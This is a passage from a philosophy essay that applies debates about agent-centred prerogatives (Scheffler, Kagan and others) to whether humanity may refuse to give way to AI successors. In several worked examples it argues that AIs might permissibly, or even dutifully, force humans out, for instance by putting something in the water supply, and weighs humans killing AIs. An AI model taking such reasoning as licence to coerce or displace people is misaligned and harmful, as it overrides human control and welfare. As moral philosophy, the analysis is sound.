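These difficulties arise because the accounts assume that a reason to protect your own good tends to *require* you to protect it. Hurka and Shubert, Muñoz, and Pummer have each developed views without this assumption. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the factor that competes with the duty to promote the good could have weight even if it only permits. A duty's strength is its tendency to make an act required, and a permission's strength is its tendency to make an act permitted. When the permission is stronger, you may put your own good first, but you don't have to. When the duty is stronger, you must do what is best.

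The table shows what each account implies if giving way costs humans 100 units. The weights are invented.

| Account | Others gain 300 | Others gain 600 | Others gain 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heyd: no common measure | Either | Either | Either |
| Nagel: humans' own reasons count 10 times as much | Must refuse | Must refuse | Must give way |
| Parfit: humans' own reasons count 5 to 15 times as much | Must refuse | Either | Must give way |
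| Permission with a weight of 10 | Either | Either | Must give way |

Only the last account passes the test in every case. It avoids both Heyd's problem and Nagel's, although Kagan said in 1984 that it was far from clear that any coherent account of reasons could.

But a permission can have a coherent structure and still lack a justification. Someone could propose that only left-handed people have a permission, with a weight of ten, to keep their money. They could then sometimes decline to help, would sometimes have to help, and could always choose to be generous. This rule is absurd, yet it passes the three-part test as well as the sensible one does. A defender still has to explain why the cost to the agent should carry a permissive weight when left-handedness shouldn't.

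A purely permissive factor would also, oddly, give humans permission to survive but no special reason to. They would have reason to survive only insofar as their survival contributed to the impartial good, which favours the successors. The Encyclopedia notes that many philosophers think people have a distinct, non-moral reason to seek what is best for themselves, which this kind of view leaves out. A defender of humanity could put that reason back, but would then have to explain why it never makes giving way a mistake, which was Nagel's difficulty.

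### Does caring more about your own projects justify the permission?

Scheffler tries to supply the missing reason. Bernard Williams had objected that consequentialism undermines people's integrity because it can require them to abandon the projects that define who they are. Scheffler thinks this objection points to something important whether or not it succeeds. Each person has a point of view from which they care about their own projects out of proportion to how much those projects matter from an impersonal standpoint. He calls this the independence of the personal point of view and thinks a morality for persons has to take account of it.

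He describes two ways to do so. Under the *maximization strategy*, we count the hardship of giving up a project when we compare outcomes, and require the act that lets the most people pursue their projects successfully. Under the *liberation strategy*, we free people from always having to do what is impersonally best.

A consequentialist who followed the maximization strategy would count the grief of people who long for grandchildren, the disappointment of those who hoped their language or religion would last, and the successors' projects. If the successors were far more numerous and their projects usually went well, she would tell humanity to give way and consider its feelings fully accounted for. Under the liberation strategy, humans could still act on their concern for the human future even if the impartial calculation favoured the successors.

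Scheffler claims only that liberation is one rational way to take account of personal independence. He allows that maximization is rational too, that the choice between them may depend on a person's basic moral attitudes, and that someone without the relevant attitude could reject the prerogative. He also admits that his argument wouldn't persuade an egoist to accept limits on the prerogative. His rationale therefore doesn't explain why people must ever make a sacrifice, which is one of the things it must explain to pass Kagan's test.

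Kagan accepts the reasoning behind maximization. If abandoning a project makes someone's life worse, that loss belongs in the calculation. But he finds no comparable reasoning behind liberation. Scheffler concludes that people needn't act from an impersonal standpoint because they typically don't. Kagan objects that people typically do many things they shouldn't, and the fact that they will do them anyway is no reason to permit them. Caring more about your own projects may explain why you want a permission, but it doesn't justify one.

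Other kinds of favouritism show the problem. Many people care more about their own ethnic group than about everyone else, and this tendency may run deep in human psychology, but hardly anyone thinks it permits them to give that group's interests ten times their real weight. Scheffler could reply that having your own point of view is essential to being a person, while favouring a group is not. That difference is real, but it doesn't help humanity's case, because caring about your species looks more like favouring a group than like having a point of view.

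Other philosophers find the idea of "reflecting" human nature obscure. Bennett (1989), in *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, suggests that Scheffler's argument makes sense if morality expresses attitudes and practical decisions instead of recording truths. People would then have some choice about which morality to accept, and could sensibly choose one that leaves room for their natural concerns. Scheffler says his project doesn't depend on any particular theory of what morality is. If Bennett is right, however, a convinced successionist could choose a morality that lacks prerogatives without getting any fact wrong.

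Lichtenberg (1983), in *The Right, the All Right, and the Good*, worries that Scheffler's argument makes sacrifice look undesirable, not just optional. If people lose something of ultimate value when they abandon their projects, it seems better for them to keep those projects. Someone whose own project is to do as much good as possible can give everything away with her integrity intact, but anyone else would be betraying herself. By this reasoning, only people who already longed for better successors could properly give way. Scheffler has a good answer. As Bennett explains it, the personal point of view supports release from demands, if it supports anything, so it can't be a source of further restrictions, just as a patient's right to refuse an operation doesn't make it wrong to have one.

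### Motivation and the value of commitments

Kagan suggests two ways to improve on Scheffler, though he isn't sure that either works. One is to argue that a general requirement to promote the good would lack the motivation that genuine moral requirements need. The other is to argue that commitments and close relationships are valuable, and that people need some moral independence to have them.

Kagan makes similar arguments in his later book, *The limits of morality* (1989). He claims that morality's demands reach into every moment of our lives and that we all fall short of them, and adds, "The claim is deeply counterintuitive. But it is true." In his *Précis of The limits of morality* (1991), he describes the book as an attack on the common belief in both prerogatives and constraints.

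In a review of the book, Eriksson (1991) explains how it begins. Most people think you must save a drowning child if the sacrifice is small, but needn't if it is large enough. Kagan thinks it implausible that your reason to save the child disappears at that point, since the child's need hasn't changed. He finds it more plausible that you have the same reason throughout, and that people who believe in permissions must explain why a large sacrifice stops it from being decisive.

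This argument is less secure for creating successors. If Mogensen's Non-Requiring View is right, nobody is ever required to create them, so there is no requirement that a large sacrifice would need to override. AIs that already exist are more like the child, so humanity would still have an ordinary reason to help them.

According to the argument from motivation, a reason can't ground a duty unless it can move people to act, and impartial reasons may not move people enough when the sacrifice is large. Kagan doesn't decide whether duties depend on motivation, but argues that impartial reasons can move people to make even large sacrifices. You would do far more for a starving man in your living room than for one you had read about in a newspaper, because his suffering would be vivid to you. Kagan regards pale beliefs, which lack this vividness, as a cognitive failing, and thinks that people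 with vivid beliefs would tend to act for the general good. Realising this could itself move people to make sacrifices.

Eriksson has two good objections. First, being moved by the thought that you would help if your beliefs were more vivid isn't the same as being moved by the other person's need. Second, a vivid picture of your own sacrifice would make you more reluctant to accept it. This second problem is serious in humanity's case, because people can easily imagine a closed school or the last old couple in a village but have little idea what it would be like to be one of the successors.

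Even so, a lack of motivation doesn't excuse humanity from a slow decline. Couples in many countries already have well under two children on average, with no thought of AI successors. They might find it harder to do this for the successors' sake, but they are plainly able to have small families.

The argument from the value of commitments looks more promising. If everyone always promoted the general good, there might be no opera or ballet, and no deep friendship or love. Kagan replies, as Eriksson reports it, that a morality with permissions preserves these goods in a few places while leaving much of the world extremely bleak. He adds that if depth were valuable, people who maximised value wouldn't be shallow. Even if they did lose something important, Kagan asks why its value would create a permission instead of a duty. If that value is strong enough to resist the reason to promote the good,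 it should also be strong enough to require people to protect it. A permissive factor could avoid this result, but someone would still have to explain why the value of love or opera should permit people to protect it without requiring them to.

This value also does not seem to favour humans. Shiller's last humans would still have each other for company, and the successors would have relationships of their own. If human relationships had a value that the successors' could never match, an impartial ranking should already include it.

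### Is moral freedom valuable in itself?

Slote and Seana Shiffrin defend permissions by appealing to *moral autonomy*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the freedom to make a wide range of choices among morally permissible options. If you always had to do what was best, you would rarely have more than one permissible option.

According to Eriksson, Kagan thinks an argument of this kind assumes what it should prove. Consequentialists accept that their theory leaves people with few permissible options, but not that this deprives people of anything morality should protect. A ban on burglary also removes options, and nobody thinks it wrongs burglars. Some choices do seem to deserve more protection, and whether to have children is a good candidate because it shapes the rest of a person's life. But a consequentialist can count the value of making that choice when she compares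 outcomes.

She can also point out that a duty to give way wouldn't stop anyone from having children. They would lose only the ability to have them without doing wrong. It is hard to explain why that ability is valuable without assuming that having children is permissible, which is what the argument was supposed to show. It is similarly unclear whether defences that appeal to people's rights, their ownership of their bodies and resources, or their moral status explain the permission or only restate it.

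### Does the duty itself need a justification?

Kagan expects defenders of the permission to do most of the explaining, and some philosophers think he shouldn't. Lichtenberg complains that Scheffler starts from a duty to do whatever is best without questioning it, when the idea is an extraordinary one. The complaint applies to Kagan as well. Someone can think that the rightness of an act depends on how much good it does without thinking that only the best act is right. Jeremy Bentham, for instance, held that an act conforms to the principle of utility if it tends to increase happiness more than it reduces it, so an act could be right even if another would have been better.

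Some of the history counts against Lichtenberg, who also quotes Henry Sidgwick's remark that a utilitarian must think it always wrong to knowingly do anything except what best promotes universal happiness. A lower standard would also have problems. If people had to achieve only two thirds of the good they could, humanity might be free to withhold the desert even if handing it over required no sacrifice. Humanity might also have to make an enormous sacrifice to reach two thirds, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a standard like this takes no account of how much people must sacrifice to meet it.

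Kagan uses the case of a drowning child to argue that there is a standing reason to promote the good. But a reason to do what is best is not yet a duty to do it. The duty is attractive because you are only one person among many who matter equally, so favouring yourself seems to ignore how much the others matter. *Resisting the Seductive Appeal of Consequentialism* argues against this that impartially doing the most good isn't the only rational way to recognise that each person matters, and offers a Kantian alternative. In a preface written in 1993, Scheffler similarly asked consequentialists to defend their purely impersonal conception of morality, since the rationale for a prerogative seems no less compelling than the one for consequentialism.

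Kagan also seems to treat intuitions unevenly. According to Eriksson, he won't let an intuition support a moral theory unless something else supports the intuition. Yet his argument for the standing reason relies on the judgement that you must save the child. If that judgement can count without further support, so can the judgement that you may keep both your kidneys. Kagan could fairly reply that he can start from a reason to help because nearly everyone accepts it, but nearly everyone accepts the permission too.

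The failure of Heyd, Nagel and Scheffler to justify the permission therefore leaves it unexplained, but doesn't refute it. In 1984 Kagan wrote only that if the intuition remains impossible to defend, we may have to face the possibility that it is wrong. There is more reason than usual to worry about this with succession, because humans would be judging their own case, and evolution would have attached them to their descendants whether or not it was morally permissible. But intuitions about helping others may also be unreliable here, because they come from cases in which the others already exist.

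### Would the successors have to give way too?

Garrett Cullity argues that a morality without permissions undermines itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. Suppose it would be wrong to spend $1,000 on your own pleasures because the money could save other people. If you give it away, those people can spend it on their own pleasures, which would also be wrong. But surely you can't have a duty to enable others to do what it would be wrong for you to do. The problem disappears if they are permitted to spend some of the money on themselves, but in that case you are too.

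Richard Arneson replies that this confuses what is right with what is good. Pleasure is still good for people who act wrongly in pursuing it, and people in great need would gain more from the $1,000 than you would. Your gift therefore produces more good even if it enables them to act wrongly. This reply rebuts the charge of contradiction, but it doesn't show that a morality without permissions is correct.

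Neither philosopher was writing about replacement, so this application of their dispute is new. Suppose humanity could give way to one population of successors, the Firsts, who could later give way to another, the Seconds, with better lives still. Without prerogatives, humans must hand over their land to the Firsts, who would then do wrong by keeping it from the Seconds. Cullity could ask why humans should have to make room for beings who may stay on land that others would use better, when humans may not. If the Firsts may stay, it seems humans may too.

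Arneson's reply also works here. Suppose the land would support 1,000 units of well-being under humans, 6,000 under the Firsts and 10,000 under the Seconds. If humans gave way and the Firsts wrongly stayed, there would still be 5,000 more units than under humans. If the Firsts also gave way, there would be another 4,000. A consequentialist can therefore require both humans and the Firsts to give way without contradiction.

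The series is stranger than the charity case. Money goes from rich to poor, and the duty to give ends once another gift would hurt the giver as much as it helped anyone else. Land would go to whoever could live best on it, and each population that received it would be the next to give it up. The duty would end only when no further replacement would do more good than harm. If a much better design appeared every century and each decline took most of a thousand years, every population would have to start leaving soon after it arrived. A consequentialist would count the harm done by all these transitions and might tell humanity to wait for a design that would last, but this would be a reason to delay, not a permission to refuse. If designs kept improving forever, there might be no best time to give way, because waiting a little longer would always be better, although never giving way would be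 worst of all.

A prerogative could stop the series of replacements. With an M of 10, the humans in the worked example could refuse a gain of up to 1,000 units, so they must make room for the Firsts, who would add 5,000. The Firsts have richer lives, and those alive when the Seconds become possible would lose 700 units by giving way. They could refuse a gain of up to 7,000, and the Seconds would add only 4,000, so the Firsts may stay. Anyone who wants humanity to make way for successors who could then stay may therefore need to grant those successors a prerogative, and would have to answer Kagan's question about what justifies it.

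## Why would a permission to refuse also permit harm?

Kagan argues that even if someone could justify giving your own interests extra weight, the resulting permission would be far too broad. Scheffler's formula is a *pure-cost prerogative*, which means that it compares only the sizes of gains and losses. So if it permits you to allow a loss for your own sake, it also permits you to inflict that loss.

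### The rich uncle

Kagan imagines that you could inherit $10,000 by killing your rich uncle. Hardly anyone thinks you may kill him. But most people also think you needn't pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life, and a pure-cost prerogative can't treat these two choices differently.

Suppose that $10,000 is worth 1 unit of well-being to you and that death deprives its victim of 1,000 units. If you keep your money and let the stranger die, you are 1 unit better off than if you had paid, and someone else is 1,000 units worse off. The formula allows this only if M is at least 1,000. If you kill your uncle, the gain and the loss are the same, so the formula allows that under the same condition. No value of M therefore permits you to keep your money but forbids you to kill your uncle. If M were lower, you could not kill your uncle, but you would also have to pay to save the stranger. With an M of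 10, you would have to save the stranger even if you lost 99 units by doing so, which is 99 times what the $10,000 is worth to you.

Changing how M works doesn't help either. If M rises with the size of your sacrifice, it is still the same in both cases, because you stand to lose or gain the same amount. An absolute limit is worse, because it would let you kill any number of people to escape being tortured to death.

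Scheffler's theory permits more killing than consequentialism, which already has a reputation for permitting too much because it requires you to kill one innocent person if that will save two others. Consequentialism permits a killing only when no other option has a better outcome, so it would normally protect your uncle. Scheffler's theory contains no constraints, so it permits every killing that consequentialism permits, and also some that make the world worse. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if you may save your own life instead of two other people's, and killing is no worse than letting die, you may also kill two people to save yourself, which consequentialism forbids.

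Scheffler objects that the two cases don't match, because one victim is a relative and the other a stranger. For a fairer comparison, we would ask whether you must pay $10,000 to stop someone else from murdering your uncle, and perhaps you must. He doesn't pursue the objection because he assumes Kagan could find a better pair of cases. Replacement provides one, because the same AIs can be the victims in both.

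### Keeping the land by killing

If humans could keep their land by refusing to give way, even a pure-cost prerogative would forbid them to kill for it. Killing the AIs would gain humans nothing, so giving human interests ten times the weight would not justify taking the AIs' lives. Harm becomes a serious option only when refusing isn't enough, as when an old treaty is about to transfer the land to the AIs. This example assumes that the treaty doesn't bind the present generation, so humans would not be breaking a promise.

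Suppose, in one situation, that the AIs' power supply is failing and they will die unless humans give them land and energy. Humans would lose 100 units by giving way, and the AIs would lose 600 if humans refused. As before, an M of 10 lets humans refuse. In a second situation, the AIs have plenty of power but will receive the land under the treaty unless humans kill them first. Humans again save 100 units by keeping the land and the AIs again lose 600, so the formula also lets humans kill them.

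These figures leave out the AI lives that would begin only if humans gave way. Someone who holds Mogensen's Non-Requiring View, on which we are never required to create good new lives, needs no prerogative to justify declining to create them. That reason for refusing doesn't justify killing AIs that already exist. Kagan's argument is a problem only for people who defend refusal by giving extra weight to what humans would lose.

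They might reply that it is sometimes permissible to kill an innocent person for your own sake. In an example that the Encyclopedia discusses, a fat man who has been thrown off a cliff will crush you unless you vaporise him with a ray gun. Many people think you may fire, although he has done nothing wrong. *Agent-Relative Prerogatives to Do Harm* (2016) argues that people sometimes have a prerogative to harm others who have done nothing to make themselves liable to harm.

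But neither the uncle nor the AIs are about to crush anyone, and the slow decline that humans want to avoid wouldn't shorten anyone's life. Many philosophers who would let you fire at the falling man also deny that you may kill someone as a means to your own ends. Killing the uncle or the AIs would be killing as a means, since the nephew inherits because his uncle is dead, and humans keep the land because no AIs are left to receive it. You could therefore accept that you may fire the ray gun and still reject Harm, but a pure-cost prerogative alone wouldn't explain the difference.

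### What may the successors do to humans?

A prerogative belongs to every agent who has the relevant sort of point of view, and Scheffler's rationale doesn't mention species. If the successors care about their own projects as people do, they hold the same permission. Humans could claim it for themselves alone only by arguing that human interests matter more, and then they might not need a prerogative.

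Suppose humans and AIs both want a piece of land, and either could take it by force. Humans would lose 100 units without it. For simplicity, suppose the winning side gains exactly what the land is worth to it, and the losing side's total loss, including any deaths, is exactly what the land was worth to that side. The table shows who may use force when M is 10.

| What the AIs have at stake | May humans use force? | May the AIs use force? |
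|---|---|---|
| 5 units | Yes | No |
| 50 units | Yes | Yes |
| 600 units | Yes | Yes |
| 5,000 units | No | Yes |

Both sides may fight whenever neither has more than M times as much at stake as the other. If M were 1, both would be permitted to fight only when the stakes were equal. Raising M to give humans more protection also gives the AIs more freedom to attack them. If M were 1.25 million, an AI would be permitted to kill a million people to save itself, even if its life were worth no more than a human's.

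Consequentialists might already allow the AIs to use force when they have more to gain than humans have to lose. The prerogative also allows force in cases where the AIs have less to gain. In the second row, the AIs may take land worth 100 units to humans but only 50 to themselves.

The result is a war in which neither side does wrong. Something similar may be true of the falling man. According to the Encyclopedia, the case for a prerogative to shoot him is stronger if he is also permitted to kill you to stop you shooting, and if nobody else is permitted to take sides. Mutual permission to kill may be tolerable between two people in a freak accident, but it is a poor way to settle relations between two populations.

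Defenders of humanity presumably also want it to be wrong for the successors to force humans out. *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2005) argues that a personal prerogative doesn't serve its purpose unless other people are forbidden to suppress its exercise, even for the general good. Scheffler's theory contains no such prohibition. Adding one would give humans some protection against Force, but they would have to respect the AIs' prerogative too.

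### Does killing cost the killer too much?

In a later essay answering Kagan, Scheffler accepts that, other things equal, his original prerogative lets you inflict any loss that it lets you allow. But he thinks refraining from harm and preventing it seldom require equal sacrifices from the agent. Preventing deaths in a distant famine could take a large share of your money, while you give up almost nothing by not posting poisoned food to the victims. So a permission to let people starve isn't usually also a permission to poison them.

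He thinks the uncle example hides a similar difference, because it treats $10,000 as the same cost in both cases. People tend to mind losing money they have more than missing out on money they never had. A typical murderer might also suffer fear, shame and self-loathing, lose the people he loves, and go to prison. If these harms amount to a loss of 50 units and the inheritance is worth 1, the murder leaves him 49 units worse off, so there is no gain for M to multiply. The murderer is therefore permitted to keep the $10,000 he already has without being permitted to kill for another $10,000.

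This is a good reply to the example as Kagan describes it, but much less convincing for replacement. Humans already have the land, so losing it under the treaty would mean giving up something familiar, just as giving way voluntarily would. The distinction between surrendering a benefit and failing to acquire one therefore no longer applies.

The other penalties would shrink too. A few officials could make the decision, and machines could carry it out by cutting the power to distant buildings. If the public approved, nobody would be prosecuted or shunned. Many people would doubt that the AIs had ever felt anything, and the rest could tell themselves that someone else was responsible. People could still enjoy the land, just as others have lived contentedly for generations on land that their ancestors took by killing.

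Killing the AIs would horrify some people, and their distress reduces what humans gain by it. The AIs lose 600 units, so with an M of 10, killing them becomes wrong only if humans gain less than 60. Humans save 100 units by keeping the land, so horror, guilt and damage to society would have to amount to more than 40 units. That might happen if everyone had to watch, but it is hard to believe that a remote operation most people rarely thought about would do humans that much harm.

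### Agents without scruples

Scheffler considers the objection that his reply favours psychopaths. A man who can murder his uncle without remorse gets the money without that burden, so he would be permitted to kill in some cases where a decent man would not.

Perhaps ordinary people find killing so much worse than letting die only because they learned to from ordinary morality. Scheffler's theory doesn't hold that killing is worse in itself. If everyone came to believe the theory, decent people might lose their special horror of killing, and they would then have the same permission to kill as the psychopath.

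Scheffler answers that having the same attitude to killing and letting die needn't be a problem. If letting the stranger die would torment you as much as murdering your uncle would, it is better for you, as well as for them, to save the stranger and leave your uncle alone. He also doubts that people recoil from killing only because morality tells them to. They may find ordinary morality appealing because it fits a reaction they already have. Some of the penalties for killing also don't depend on conscience. A murderer with no remorse can still go to prison, and even if he avoids it, his lack of remorse doesn't prove that killing was good for him.

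A life can go badly in ways that a person never notices, so perhaps survival would be worth much less to humans if they had secured it by committing a massacre. But a defender has to explain why it would be worth less without simply saying that the massacre was wrong, because we are using the gains and losses to work out *whether* it was wrong. A defender could say that killers become less able to love or trust. That may be true of most people, but it needn't be true of every agent.

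Scheffler's reply might not hold for the successors. With the control over minds that Shiller expects, designers could build AIs that killed without remorse and still had excellent friendships. Under that reply, those AIs would have more moral freedom to kill humans than AIs with a conscience. A human government could similarly make killing AIs easier to justify by convincing its citizens that AIs feel nothing. Scheffler's reply may often give the right verdict, but whether you may kill your uncle shouldn't depend on how you would feel afterwards.

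### What if everyone killed for gain?

Scheffler's other reply is that a general practice of killing for gain would be much worse for everyone else than a general practice of not giving, even if each killer gained no more than each person who keeps his money. People rarely spend large sums on saving strangers, and the world as it is, though bad, is bearable. If people routinely killed to advance their own projects, the world would be closer to a war of all against all.

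The difficulty, as Scheffler recognises, is that his prerogative applies to one act at a time, and no single murder turns a society into a war zone. He suggests assessing rules instead. We would compare the general effects of each rule with the burden on the people who have to follow it, still giving some extra weight to agents' own interests. A ban on harming others for your own advantage might do well on this test, because the benefit of living without such harm could easily outweigh the loss of the opportunity to inflict it.

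Scheffler finds this plausible but admits it needs more work. Someone would have to explain how to balance the agent's interests against everyone else's when assessing a rule rather than an act. Another problem is that the argument might support only a rule of thumb, which would not apply to a killing whose own effects were clearly too small to make it wrong.

Humanity might have to decide about replacement only once. If there is only one population of AIs and nobody will copy what humans do to it, destroying it won't start a general practice. Any resulting fear or distrust would count against destroying the AIs, but the victims couldn't retaliate, and people might trust each other as much as before. If we assess the act alone, the figures are still 600 and 100, and humans are permitted to kill the AIs.

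A rule can cover a single choice, just as a speed limit applies on an empty road. But the best rule isn't obviously a simple ban. It might include an exception for a species that faces its own end, which would apply so rarely that it could do little damage.

The best answer is that people would abuse the exception. Governments readily claim that the survival of their people is at stake, and a simple ban could save many lives by denying them that excuse. This is a strong reason to teach people the simple ban, but a weaker reason to think that killing would be wrong in the rare case the exception was meant for. The Encyclopedia raises a similar doubt about *rule-consequentialism*, which judges acts by the rules that would have the best results if a large majority of people accepted them. It questions whether the rightness of a real act can plausibly depend on what would happen if people accepted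 a rule. If humans knew that nobody would follow their example, they could reasonably ask why it matters what would happen if everyone did.

The choice might recur, however. If better designs kept appearing, each population would have the same opportunity to destroy its intended replacements. Humans could kill the first successors, or those successors could survive and later kill their own. Such killing would be a horrible general practice, so Scheffler's reply has more force here.

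The force of Kagan's challenge depends on whether lives that never begin count as losses. If they do, refusing to give way and killing the existing AIs both prevent the same enormous number of future lives. The deaths of a few existing AIs add very little to that loss, so killing is only slightly worse than refusing. If lives that never begin don't count, killing is much worse than refusing, but humans would then seldom need a prerogative to refuse.

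Scheffler claims these two replies show that his theory permits less harm for personal advantage than Kagan suggests. He doesn't claim that they rule out all such harm, and he accepts that they won't satisfy people who want an absolute ban. Such people will probably feel that a prerogative which only compares quantities can't give enough importance to the difference between harming someone and failing to help.

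## Can the permission be limited to conduct that does no harm?

Scheffler's two replies to the uncle example reduce the harm that a prerogative permits but don't eliminate it. A ban on harming could be added to the prerogative, and Scheffler considers this option in the same essay, calling it a *no-harm prerogative*. It lets you give your own interests extra weight, provided that you don't harm others in pursuit of anything less than the best outcome. Scheffler started with a no-harm version in his 1977 doctoral dissertation, then replaced it with the pure-cost version in his book because of an objection that he later came to think inconclusive.

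### Harm that falls short of the best

An act is *non-optimal* if some other act open to you would have a better outcome. Suppose you could break a stranger's arm to win a race. The outcome would be better if you lost, so this harm is non-optimal and the no-harm prerogative forbids it. Now suppose breaking the arm is the only way to save two lives. This harm is optimal, and the no-harm prerogative permits it. A constraint against harming could forbid breaking the arm in both cases.

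Scheffler illustrates the rule with a man called Edward, who has three options. We can fill in the details by supposing that Edward would most like to spend Saturday in his garden, which has the worst outcome but harms nobody. He could instead take his neighbour's car without asking and deliver blankets to a shelter, which would do more good than gardening but harm the neighbour. Or he could give a kidney to a stranger, which would do the most good and require the greatest sacrifice. The no-harm prerogative lets him garden or give the kidney, but it forbids him to take the car, even though that would do more good than gardening. Scheffler's explanation is that, by harming someone else, Edward would gain an advantage for himself compared with doing what is best.

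Kagan's later book describes a similar view, which he calls neo-moderate. It permits any harm that improves the overall outcome, so Edward could take the car. Scheffler's rule is stricter, since it permits a harmful act only if that act has the best outcome of all the acts available. He also thinks the name "no-harm" is slightly misleading, because his arguments apply equally to lies, theft and other wrongs.

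The rule correctly forbids humanity from choosing Harm. Killing the AIs to keep the land has a worse outcome than giving way, so humans may not do it, even if the pure-cost formula would have allowed it. The argument assumes that keeping the land without attacking anyone does no harm, so humans may still choose Refuse.

### Is there room for such a rule?

The objection that once persuaded Scheffler to abandon the rule is that it is unstable. The rationale for a prerogative is that people care about their own projects out of proportion to how much those projects matter impersonally. That is equally true whether they pursue a project by harming others or by failing to help them, so the rationale gives no reason to permit one and forbid the other. Anyone who adds the ban must think it worse to inflict a loss for your own advantage than to allow the same loss for the same advantage. It is hard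 to see why unless harming is worse in general. But then it should still be worse when it would have the best outcome, which leads to a full constraint on harming. Any doubt about whether constraints have a rationale therefore applies to the no-harm prerogative too.

According to Scheffler, Kagan made an objection of this kind to neo-moderate views in his 1982 dissertation but left it out of the book based on the dissertation. Scheffler lists Kagan, Frances Kamm and Larry Alexander among the critics who have gone further and argued something close to the claim that consistency requires anyone who accepts a prerogative to accept constraints as well.

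To answer the objection, Scheffler needs a reason against non-optimal harm that isn't also a reason against optimal harm. He offers two candidates.

One is the argument about rules that he used against the uncle example. That argument supports banning harm for personal gain because the ban would make things go better, so it doesn't obviously support banning harm that makes things go best.

But people are bad at judging which harms are for the best. Officials who clear a district for a dam usually believe that the dam will do more good than harm, and they are often wrong. Once we assess rules by their general effects, we must also ask what would happen if everyone felt free to harm others whenever it seemed optimal. The best rule might forbid that too, and the argument would then support something close to a full constraint. Scheffler's position remains consistent, but its defenders must explain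 why we shouldn't assess the permission to do optimal harm in the same way.

Scheffler's other candidate is a practical argument, which he thinks has considerable force. It is easier to teach people not to harm others than to teach them to prevent harm, and easier for them to absorb and act on the lesson. Prohibitions on harming also fit the way people naturally think about agency and about who caused what. By itself, this wouldn't show that harming is worse than failing to help. But a theory with a prerogative already permits some non-optimal acts and forbids others, so it has to draw a line somewhere, and ease of teaching is a sensible reason to draw it at harm. Ease of teaching would not, however, be a reason to forbid optimal acts that cause harm.

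The practical argument has some force, but the rule that is easy to teach is "don't harm people". "Don't harm people unless doing so would have the best outcome of any act available to you" is about as hard to apply as consequentialism. Scheffler could reply that the practical argument only settles where to draw the line among non-optimal acts, and gives no reason to forbid optimal ones. He would then have to accept that people should learn a simpler rule than the true one, or else give up much of the simplicity that made the rule attractive.

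### How much has Scheffler shown?

Scheffler claims little for either candidate reason. He thinks some readers will find one or both convincing, but his argument needs only the possibility of such a reason. According to the instability objection, nothing could, even in principle, count against non-optimal harm without also supporting constraints. Two consistent and fairly reasonable examples are enough to cast doubt on that, even if both turn out to be mistaken.

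He also declines to use the easiest argument for the no-harm version, that the pure-cost version has intolerable results. He had likewise refused to accept constraints on the basis of their intuitive appeal. He concludes that a prerogative has a rationale and needn't take the pure-cost form, though why it should take the no-harm form may remain an open question. He had also left open what is wrong with egoism.

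Kagan complained that most arguments for a permission to do less than the best conflict with other parts of ordinary morality. The no-harm prerogative avoids some of those conflicts, and it shows that someone can permit Refuse because of what humans would lose by giving way without also permitting Harm. But Scheffler has shown only that the prerogative might have a principled rationale, meaning a reason deeper than the intuition that killing for gain is wrong. Both of his candidate rationales also give a strange explanation of why killing is wrong. If humans cut the power to a building full of AIs to keep their land, the main thing wrong with it is surely what they do to the AIs, and the difficulty of teaching people any other rule seems irrelevant.

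Scheffler sees hybrid theories mainly as a challenge to both consequentialists and defenders of ordinary morality. He thinks it is dangerous for consequentialists to object that these theories conflict with firm moral convictions, since consequentialism does too. Defenders of ordinary morality still have to find a rationale for constraints or explain why the lack of one doesn't matter.

### Who may force humanity out?

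The ban on non-optimal harm doesn't protect humanity from Force. In the worked example, giving way makes the humans now alive 100 units worse off and others 600 units better off. Suppose humans have refused and cannot be persuaded. The AIs could force them to stop having children, perhaps by putting something in the water supply, harming them by a further 200 units. The outcome would still be 300 units better than if humans stayed. If the AIs have no better option, this is optimal harm, and the no-harm prerogative permits it.

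Humans would have more protection if argument alone could persuade them to give way, because compulsion would then do 200 units of unnecessary harm and the AIs would not be permitted to use it. Once humans make it clear that they will never agree, persuasion is no longer an option and Force becomes permissible. Compulsion might also do so much harm that it is no longer the best option. If it did 550 units of extra harm, for example, the AIs would have to leave humans alone. But humans would lose that protection if the number of potential successors were large enough.

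The AIs might even have a duty to use force. A prerogative excuses people from doing what is best only when it would require a sacrifice. AIs that would enjoy the extra land would sacrifice nothing by taking it, so the duty to promote the good would require them to take it. Under Mogensen's Non-Requiring View, they would have no such duty, but the good lives that followed could still justify the use of force.

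Humans would not be free to fight back either. If they killed or injured AIs to stay, the outcome would be worse than if they were forced out, so they would be doing non-optimal harm. Under the pure-cost prerogative, both sides could often use violence against each other. The no-harm prerogative, like consequentialism, permits violence only when it produces the best outcome. This avoids a war in which neither side does wrong, but it takes away humans' permission to defend themselves as well as to attack.

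The AIs would not be safe from replacement either. If they were the Firsts, and the Seconds could live much better on the same land, anyone would be permitted to kill the Firsts to make room, as long as no gentler method would work and the gain was large enough.

The table compares the no-harm prerogative with the alternatives, assuming that an M of 10 is enough to permit humanity's refusal, that killing the AIs has a worse outcome than giving way, and that compulsion is the best option open to those who would use it.

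| Option | Pure-cost prerogative | No-harm prerogative | Prerogative with an absolute constraint on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Way | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Refuse | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Harm | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Force | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |

Without a constraint, humans do nothing wrong by refusing to give way, but the AIs also do nothing wrong by removing them. Most people who defend refusal also want the ban on suppressing other people's prerogatives that *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* defends and traces to Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State and Utopia*. Such a ban is a constraint because it applies even when breaking it would have the best outcome.

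### Why constraints seem paradoxical

Imagine that five armed groups are each about to force the people of a different island to give way. You can stop all five, but only by forcing the people of a sixth island to give way yourself. Nothing else of moral importance depends on your choice. A full constraint against force forbids you to act, so the people of five islands will be forced to give way instead of those of one, even though there is presumably a moral reason to prevent such force.

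In *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, Scheffler asks how it can be rational to forbid a bad act that would reduce the number of equally bad acts and have no other relevant effect. The puzzle comes from what he calls *maximizing rationality*. If you accept that a goal is desirable, and one of two options is certain to achieve it better, then other things equal it is rational to choose that option. Consequentialists reason this way about the general good, but everyone does so about some goals, as when a person who wants to catch a train takes the faster road to the station. Scheffler therefore thinks people can find such prohibitions puzzling without being consequentialists.

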